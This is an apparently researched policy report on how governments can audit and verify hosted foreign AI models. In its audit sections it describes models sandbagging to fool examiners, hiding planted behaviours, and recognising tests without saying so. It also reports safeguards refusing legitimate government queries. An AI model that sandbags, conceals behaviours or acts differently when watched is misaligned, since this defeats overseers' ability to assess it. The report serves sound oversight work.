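This is direct evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model, and only one team had a customer's level of access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two a government should press for. Someone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets only the weights.

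A larger experiment produced less simple results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would usually not admit to. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a foreign ministry would fear. An AI agent investigated each model many times and ended each investigation with ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

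The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations across all the behaviours when it used ordinary conversation. The best tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of raw text without the usual conversation format, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped the agent with some versions and hindered it on others, and none did as well overall as the best tools that worked only through text. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

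A real audit would be harder in one respect, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also think that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and human experts or a stronger agent might have done better.

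The best tool in *AuditBench* didn't need the weights, but it did need control over the raw text that goes into the model. Many hosted services put every request into a conversation format and don't give customers that control. A government might get much of the benefit of deeper access by negotiating for this control alone, and the developer would give up much less than if it handed over the model.

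A lie-detection test by Goyal and colleagues also suggests that limited access to a model can reveal a lot. They trained a program to recognise when a model was lying, using four open-weight language models, including Llama. They scored it by how often it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The program averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples and access to only the text and word probabilities, and reached 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one of the model's internal layers. Access to more layers barely improved the score.

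However, the program was much worse at detecting new kinds of lies. With full access and the most examples, it scored 0.99 on familiar lies but an average of 0.67 on new ones, and for one type it did no better than guessing. Access to a model's internals therefore helps most when examiners already have examples of the fault they are looking for, which a government worried about secret manipulation usually lacks.

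*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that even examiners who hold the models can do badly at detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and tried to fool a second team that had to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two once it could also train them. An exercise with five models and a determined opponent can't give a general success rate, but it shows that having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that examiners will find its hidden abilities.

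Further training restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, even though the examiners had trouble identifying them. A state that has the weights can do this training before it measures a model's abilities, whereas a state that rents the model needs the developer to do it.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is also less informative if a model can tell that it is being examined. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model behaved as its developer intended. In 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the wider problem. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill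 and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If a model behaves more carefully whenever it suspects a test, a government can use 3,000 clean trials to put a limit on how often the model fails when suspicious, but can learn little from them about how often it fails in ordinary work. But a model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the results were misleading.

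Anthropic has some evidence on whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an online post by cheema (2026), examines what the company published about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A foreign ministry has little hope of working this out from the model's answers if the developer can't say.

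A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites earlier results from the British institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that governments and other outside examiners need white-box access, so that they can alter a model's internal activity to reduce its suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo's business is evaluations and it would benefit from better access, but it is hard to see how anyone could alter a model's internal activity through an ordinary hosted service.

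A ministry has one advantage over a testing institute because it uses the model for real work. It can check a sample of the answers its officials received last month, when there was no test for the model to recognise. It can also mix cases with known answers into live ones. Both methods work with black-box access, but they find faults only after officials have started to rely on the model.

### Whether the supplier runs the model that examiners tested

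Even a perfect audit applies only to the version the auditors examined. The supplier might later update the weights, change the standing instructions or add a filter, as Anthropic did in July when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. It might also switch to a compressed version to save money. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and audits to lapse when those conditions change.

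A state that holds the weights can easily check that they haven't changed. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one weight does, and compares it with the one the auditors recorded. A customer can't do this for weights in a foreign data centre, because the supplier can send the right hash while running a different model.

A government can ask the model the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. This would probably reveal if the supplier had replaced the whole model. It would be much less likely to reveal a change that affected only one customer or one subject, and the supplier might recognise the questions.

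Goyal and colleagues tested a related kind of deception on another set of small classifiers. A dishonest developer answered each question with the model's answer to a different one, chosen to be hard to detect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, regardless of how many questions it asked or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers helped, because the developer would have to fake them all consistently. The result may be too pessimistic for a ministry, since a long answer from a language model contains many more clues than a single prediction, but it shows that extra testing can't always make up for missing access.

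### Escrow, secure rooms and verified serving

Three technical and organisational arrangements could give a foreign government better evidence without handing it the model outright.

In weight escrow, a third party that both sides trust keeps a copy of the weights and uses or releases it only on agreed conditions. Businesses have long made similar arrangements for source code in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. The deposited weights would serve as an emergency copy and give auditors a fixed version to test. The third party could also rerun a small random sample of a ministry's real questions on the deposited copy and compare the answers with those from the hosted service. The comparison would have to allow for some differences, because suppliers normally add some randomness to answers and different machines can produce slightly different results.

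Escrow is well established in law, but its use for frontier model weights is not. The third party holding the weights would need expensive computers to run the model and very strong protection against theft. The developer would also have to deposit new weights every time it changed the model, which it might find intolerable if it released updates every few weeks.

Inspection in a secure facility avoids giving anyone a copy. Examiners work on the developer's machines in a room it controls, and leave their notes behind for review. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use supervised document rooms, escorts and background checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it for the rest. Secure-facility inspection is the most mature of the arrangements, and its main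 obstacles are permission and time.

From 2010, Britain had security-cleared staff examine the equipment and source code that the Chinese company Huawei supplied to British telecoms networks. They worked at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the centre's oversight board, chaired by a senior British cyber security official, said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. One reason was that the engineers couldn't confirm that the source code they had inspected produced the software running in the networks. They had far more access to Huawei's products than any foreign customer has to a frontier model.

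Verified serving would address that problem. In one version, the model runs in a secure enclave, a sealed environment that the data centre's operator can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the weights and software it has loaded, and the ministry's computer checks the signature before it sends a question. If the enclave works properly, the supplier can't read the question either. The ministry would then have to trust the chip's designer, which would usually be another American company.

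The other version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier would prove that an answer came from a model with the agreed fingerprint, without showing the weights. The customer wouldn't have to trust any hardware, but producing such proofs takes an enormous amount of extra computing. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. The enclave version is much closer to everyday use because chipmakers already sell processors with enclave features.

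Verified serving would show that a ministry was using the audited model. It wouldn't show that the audit had found all the faults.

### Legal rights in Europe and voluntary access in Britain

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any customer for American models. Its AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Commission can demand documents and information from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that material doesn't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide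 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers belong to the Commission, so a Portuguese or Estonian ministry can't use them to inspect a model it is thinking of buying. They exist to check compliance with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether a model gives good advice about Russia. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could examine a general model but probably not a version that a developer had adapted for an intelligence service.

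Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for such models, which calls for them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Depending on the case, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, but the code doesn't specify which level of access each standard requires. A developer could therefore argue that black-box access was enough.

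Britain has no comparable legal right. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release because developers choose to share them. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Voluntary access has let the institute examine models that most governments see only when they go on sale, but three events in the autumn of 2026 showed how quickly that access can change.

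In early September, Anthropic reportedly did not offer the institute its new Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the American government.

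That suspicion soon looked justified. Later in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. An American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it let partners see the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

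*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by 11 October Washington had changed its mind and developers could again give Britain early access. The institute's test of a pre-release Mythos 5.2 suggests that access resumed. The interruption was short, but Britain had no formal way to challenge it. A British law would not have fully solved the problem, because Washington could still have told the companies not to comply.

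American law doesn't fill the gap for foreign customers. Goyal and colleagues note that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported. Most dependent states have neither Europe's legal powers nor Britain's testers, so they rely on whatever the developers and other countries' institutes publish.

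### Limits of science and limits of access

A supporter of relying on foreign models could object, with good evidence, that nobody understands domestic or open models very well either. The examiners in the sandbagging exercise had the weights and still misclassified most of the models, and Anthropic can't say how much awareness of a test changes the behaviour of a model it built. A national laboratory would have the same difficulty.

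A national model can also be unfair to the country's own citizens. *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of a bank that uses a national model for lending decisions. The model may misjudge groups who rarely appear in its training data. If a ministry wrongly refuses a citizen a benefit, that citizen needs a way to challenge the decision, wherever the model's developer is based.

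This objection is right that no government can prove a frontier model has no hidden faults, because the methods don't exist yet. But dependent states also can't run some checks that are already possible, because somebody else holds the model.

| What a state wants to know | With hosted access | With the weights on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a rare fault | It can test within the supplier's usage limits | It can run many more tests, but can't prove there is no fault |
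| Whether the model behaves differently in tests | It can compare answers in tests and real work | It can also study internal activity, though the methods are unreliable |
| Whether the model has changed since the audit | It has to trust the supplier | It can check the fingerprint |
| Why the model favours one view | It can only guess from the answers | It can investigate, but also needs the training data |

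Whether uncertainty comes from weaknesses in the science or from limits of access affects the choice between renting and owning. In the illustrative calculation, owning became worthwhile only if a state expected to lose much more from hidden faults in the foreign model than from those in its own. Weaknesses in the science do little to favour a national model because they raise the expected loss for both models, whereas limits of access raise it mainly for the hosted model, which someone could change after the audit without the customer knowing.

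A state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these limits, but the model usually comes without its training data. A few developers publish the data too, as Apertus's Swiss developers did.

When the developer hosts the model, the experiments suggest some modest requests a government could make that the developer might accept: notice of every change, control over the raw text, a view of one internal layer and several weeks for testing. A state with a large market or a respected testing institute has the best chance of getting them. Other states could ask to share the results, since testing costs no more when ten governments use the findings. The findings would apply to all ten only if the supplier gives them the same version of the model.

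## What dependence would mean inside intelligence, defence and administration

A government's inability to inspect a model matters more for some uses than for others. A hypothetical assessment unit in the defence ministry of a middle-sized American ally tells ministers every morning what a hostile neighbour's forces are doing. It receives about 2,000 reports a day, including intercepted messages, satellite summaries, embassy cables and local news. The unit used to employ 40 analysts. It now employs 15 and rents an American model, which translates the reports, picks 100 for the analysts to read and drafts the assessment. A senior analyst edits the draft and signs it.

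### An ordinary day in the unit

In routine work, the failures people notice are refusals. For example, an analyst might ask how far a nerve agent would drift from a depot that a neighbouring state has just opened, and the model might refuse because a safeguard treats the question as a request for help with a chemical weapon. The analyst can rephrase the question or phone a chemist, so the unit loses only an hour.

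In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly with the government to fix the problem. A ministry outside the United States might get the same help, but it would have to tell a foreign company why it was asking about nerve agents.

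A missed report is harder to notice, because nobody reads the 1,900 that the model leaves out. If ten of those matter each day and an analyst reads 40 of the 1,900 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 19 per cent on any given day, but over 98 per cent across 20 working days. A small daily check would therefore reveal a persistent weakness within a month, but it would be unlikely to catch a particular important report on the day it arrived.

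The analysts may also lose the skill to do the work themselves. The older ones learned what a normal week on the border looks like by reading thousands of dull reports. Recruits who only edit the model's drafts don't get that training, and the loss stays hidden while the model works.

Some evidence from medicine suggests the worry is reasonable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and reading intelligence reports is a different job. The unit could limit the loss of skill by having analysts write one assessment each week without first seeing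 the model's draft. This would also show whether they were getting worse.

### What the questions give away

The unit's questions are themselves intelligence. If its analysts spend a week asking about the load limits of bridges on one road, anyone reading those questions can guess which invasion route the ministry fears. The reader can also tell what the analysts don't know, which a finished assessment usually hides. Even to someone who can't read the questions, a surge of requests at three in the morning suggests that something has happened.

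The ministry would have no way to notice if somebody abroad read its questions, because the system would keep working and its answers would not change. All the protection therefore has to be in place beforehand.

Even if an American company runs the unit's service from a data centre in the ministry's capital, American investigators with a warrant could use the CLOUD Act to obtain stored questions, attached documents, answers and logs. The company can ask a judge to set a demand aside if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. American intelligence agencies have another route, the law behind the PRISM programme, which didn't require a separate warrant for each foreign target. PRISM could collect messages as they arrived as well as old ones. Both kinds of demand can come with a secrecy order, so the ministry might never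 hear about them.

In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He added that no such transfer had happened.

Short retention periods and encryption keys that only the ministry holds would help, but the encryption protects only stored documents, so the supplier still has a readable copy of each question while the model answers it.

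The American military avoids much of this. Its agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on partners' platforms. In her ruling, Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Anthropic also doesn't receive the risk scores that a monitoring tool gives each prompt. A closed American model therefore doesn't always expose its users to the developer, though the way most customers get it does. A foreign ministry would still need the developer, the cloud company and probably the American government to agree to the same arrangement.

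### How much government work already runs on American models

Britain is the best-documented example of a government in this position. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, rely on American models. The continuity plans, which would cover what officials do if the tools stop working, were withheld. There can be good reasons for this, since a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it also means Parliament and the public can't check whether the plans exist.

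The civil service's suite of AI tools, Humphrey, also runs on American models. In a Guardian story of June 2025, archived in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, one critic doubted that the government could regulate companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings". He wanted the government to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. Such a record would greatly help a department that can't inspect the model, because a change in the pattern of mistakes may be the first sign that the model has changed.

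In the same story the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti recalled Horizon, the Post Office computer system whose errors led to the wrongful conviction of people who ran local branches. Horizon is a particularly useful warning for administration because, while an intelligence assessment has a few demanding readers, a wrong decision about a benefit may be noticed only by the person it affects, who can rarely prove it.

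The AI tools rest on a much older dependence on cloud companies. About 95 per cent of British public bodies bought services from the giant cloud companies in 2023/24, according to The Next Web (2026), or 99 per cent counting software that runs on those companies' platforms. These figures measure cloud spending, not AI use, but they suggest that most departments will buy their models from the same companies. An outage at one company could then cut off both a model and the files it works on.

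Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) notes that the terms for such services are "subject to revision without UK consent". British governments accepted this partly because they believed, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), that closeness to Washington would bring guaranteed access to frontier technology, along with intelligence-sharing and investment. But a Commons committee warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported.

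Allied armed forces have made different choices. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The system brings together battlefield data and uses large language models among other tools. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral that gives its services access to the company's models on infrastructure under French control. Announcements like these show what a force has bought, but not which judgements depend on it. Civilian departments can also do some work with models they host themselves. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes the approach at Britain's trade department.

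### The day the supplier changes the model

Suppose the supplier replaces the hypothetical unit's model overnight with a version it considers better, and tells nobody. The next morning's draft looks the same as usual, but it calls an incursion "a realistic possibility" where the old version would have called it "likely". On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance and "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. Ministers could reasonably conclude that the danger had eased, although the neighbour's behaviour had not changed.

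To catch this, the unit could keep 200 old cases and run them through the model every week. Suppose the old version rated an attack "likely" or higher in 60 of them and the new one does so in 44, because 20 ratings fell below that line and 4 rose above it. If changes in either direction were equally probable, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 650 tries, so the unit would have good reason to call the supplier.

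But if only six of the 200 cases concern the neighbour's nuclear forces and three of those ratings fall, the unit can conclude very little, since three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four. It should collect more cases on the subjects that matter most. It should also compare both versions' ratings with what happened, because the new model's lower ratings may be more accurate.

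The best protection is for the customer to decide when the model changes. The Pentagon had this control with Claude Gov. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not alter it or shut it down, and cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before anyone used it in operations. With that arrangement, the hypothetical unit could have run the two versions side by side for a month.

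### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, nevertheless decided that it couldn't trust Claude. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed.

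On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company endangered national security and the other that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department would have done better to do this before deciding to disable the model, and a foreign ministry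 would want to finish the same work before an outage.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished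 Anthropic for speaking out.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a current overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble, and that the department acted only after the company refused the contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

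The two courts also applied different laws. The one Lin applied concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, which requires no bad intent. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", a phrase quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA fears that any supplier with firm licence terms could now count as a risk.

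Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

### What follows for a customer abroad

The two courts relied on compatible facts, though they seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can control what Claude does for the military. Lin described the period after delivery, when the usage policy is only a contract that the company has no technical means to enforce, while Katsas described training, which happens before delivery and shapes which requests a model will carry out. A fixed copy on the customer's machines therefore prevents outages, silent updates and exposure to the developer, but its behaviour still reflects the developer's training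 choices.

If the majority is right that this influence is a security risk, the argument is even stronger outside the United States. The Pentagon's supplier was an American company with a Top Secret clearance, and the department tested each version itself and could threaten to compel supply. The hypothetical ministry has none of these advantages, and its supplier also has to obey another government. During the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and an ally's defence minister could say the same about every American model the ministry rents.

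The majority's reasoning may be too broad, though. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a government that rejected models for this reason could use almost none that it hadn't built itself. A more workable test would be whether the government knows what the restrictions are and can check for them.

In the contract dispute, Anthropic held out against mass surveillance of Americans, but its ban did not extend to surveillance of people in allied countries. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The company had understandable reasons to focus on Americans' rights, but the French and Canadian governments can't count on an American developer to defend their citizens in the same way.

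A foreign customer might take some comfort from seeing a developer refuse its own government, but the consequences for the developer are less comforting. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures taken in response would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* argues that, for Britain, the legality of the case matters less than the strategy behind it, which should be "a major cause for alarm". No public evidence suggests that Washington has asked a developer to slant the answers its model gives a foreign government, but a developer that received such a request would know that refusing might cost it revenue.

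The Pentagon could also switch suppliers. It allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Those vendors were American too, so switching to them would not help a foreign ministry that fell out with Washington.

### A crisis in which the supplier's government has its own interest

Suppose the neighbour now moves two divisions to the border, and the ministry considers calling up its reserves. Washington is close to a trade agreement with the neighbour and doesn't want its ally to jeopardise it. Reports triple to 6,000 a day, and all the failures become possible at once.

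| Failure | How the unit would notice | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outage: Washington orders the supplier to suspend the service | Immediately | A fallback model on the ministry's own machines and a practised switch |
| Refusal: a new filter blocks questions about strikes across the border | Immediately, though analysts may blame their own wording | A second supplier, or a local model without the hosted filter |
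| Changed judgement: drafts more often call the troop movements an exercise | Possibly never | An assessment that analysts write before they see the draft |
| Exposure: questions about reserves reveal the plan before ministers have told anyone | Not at all | A rule that such questions never go to the hosted service |
| Lost skill: analysts struggle to sort reports by hand | Within hours, as the backlog grows | Regular practice, and keeping more staff than an ordinary day needs |

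The unit can plan for the outage, even though its effects are dramatic. If an analyst can sort 25 reports an hour, 6,000 reports take 240 hours. The old staff of 40 would have finished in six hours. The present staff of 15 would need 16 hours, and by then the next day's reports would be arriving. This estimate assumes they can still sort as fast as their predecessors did. Loss of skill would lengthen the delay, so it and the staff cuts make each other's effects worse.

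A changed judgement would be the most dangerous failure, because it would be hard to tell from a sound one. If a model's draft says that troops near a border are on exercise, it might be right, since armies do hold exercises there. An analyst who disagrees can't tell whether someone has altered the model, whether it has an innocent fault or whether it has weighed the evidence better. Ministers may provoke a war by mobilising if they ignore a sound draft, or be unprepared for an attack if they trust a slanted one.

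Deliberate slanting of a model's answers still looks much less likely than exposure of the questions put to it. Somebody would have to order the slanting, the supplier's engineers would have to carry it out for one customer on one subject, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. If it came out, American companies could lose government customers everywhere. Reading an ally's questions requires no change to the model, leaves nothing for the ally to find and uses legal powers that already exist. A ministry with limited money should therefore protect its questions first.

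### Who learned first about the weaknesses in encryption

The supplier's government sometimes has an advantage before any customer uses a model. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

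Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks, which it is responsible for protecting, to move to newer encryption faster. Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from a US briefing, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency confirmed that the weakness was new and real, but saw no immediate threat. A government that Washington hadn't briefed would have had to work from hints such as the NSA's advice, and even the companies' announcement didn't reveal which systems were at risk.

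The secrecy made sense because publishing the method would have helped criminals and hostile states as much as defenders. Most companies would also tell their own government first. But for a time the American government knew of weaknesses in systems that other countries relied on. It could have fixed its own networks first. In principle it could also have read other people's traffic, though nothing suggests that it did.

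None of the usual remedies would have given a dependent state that knowledge. The models were unreleased, so neither guaranteed access to every commercial product nor a fallback would have helped. An agreement requiring the producer state to warn its partners of such findings within a fixed time might help. Britain seems to get warnings because of its intelligence relationship with Washington, which most states don't have. But anyone can act on the practical advice. The companies said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, so the hypothetical ministry can move its links to those without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

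Researchers can also publish such results, which gives cryptographers in every country the same information on the same day. Anthropic did this on 30 November with four papers on a different family of encryption methods.

### The cost of using a worse model

Avoiding the foreign model would also do harm. Suppose 50 of the unit's daily reports matter, and that the American model misses 2 per cent of them while the best model the ministry can run itself misses 6 per cent. The ministry's model would miss three reports a day instead of one, or 500 more over 250 working days. The unit would make these extra mistakes every year to avoid a manipulation that may never happen. That would be sensible if one slanted judgement about an invasion were worse than 500 ordinary mistakes, which it might be.

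The gap may be wider in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier. Defenders who fall that far behind to stay independent also take a large risk.

Human review makes the better model safer to use only if the reviewers form their own view. A senior analyst editing a fluent draft will catch a wrong date more easily than a missing possibility. If another analyst has already read the original reports and written down how likely an attack is, any difference from the draft will be obvious. This separate assessment takes perhaps two hours of one person's time each day and maintains a skill the unit would need in an outage.

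A second supplier helps in a similar way. If two models each miss 5 per cent of the important reports and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 0.25 per cent. Models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same reports, however. If half of one model's misses are also the other's, the pair misses 2.5 per cent, which is still half of what one model misses alone. Two American suppliers provide this benefit as well as any other pair, but using both doubles the number of companies that hold the unit's questions.

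The hypothetical unit should divide its work between foreign and local models. It can send news reports and other public material to the foreign models, which will translate and rank them better than anything the ministry owns. It should keep intercepts, and any question that reveals what ministers are considering, on a local model, even if the answers are worse. It should also rehire some of the 25 analysts it let go.

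## How close a state can come without the foreign supplier

A ministry that keeps its most sensitive questions off foreign servers has to use a model it can run itself. In early December 2026, the best one it could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published a month earlier. If its government was paying for a national model, it could use that instead. Researchers can measure fairly well how far these models trail the best American ones, but putting a value on the difference is much harder.

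### Cyber attacks, where the tests are most detailed

The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 browser tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models. It also describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

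The samples are small, so no successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed models to measure their full capabilities, so a foreign ministry using the ordinary commercial service would get less help than these scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the test was easier for every model than a real attack would be.

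Researchers often express such a gap as a lag, the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open model that matches it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 exercises in skills such as finding flaws and taking software apart, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. Open models therefore seem weaker at sustaining a long task than at its individual parts, though AISI had fewer networks than exercises to test them on.

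By the autumn, open-weight models seemed to lag slightly further behind closed ones. Barry found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. After Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi and Mythos did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, even though closed models had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen during the spring.

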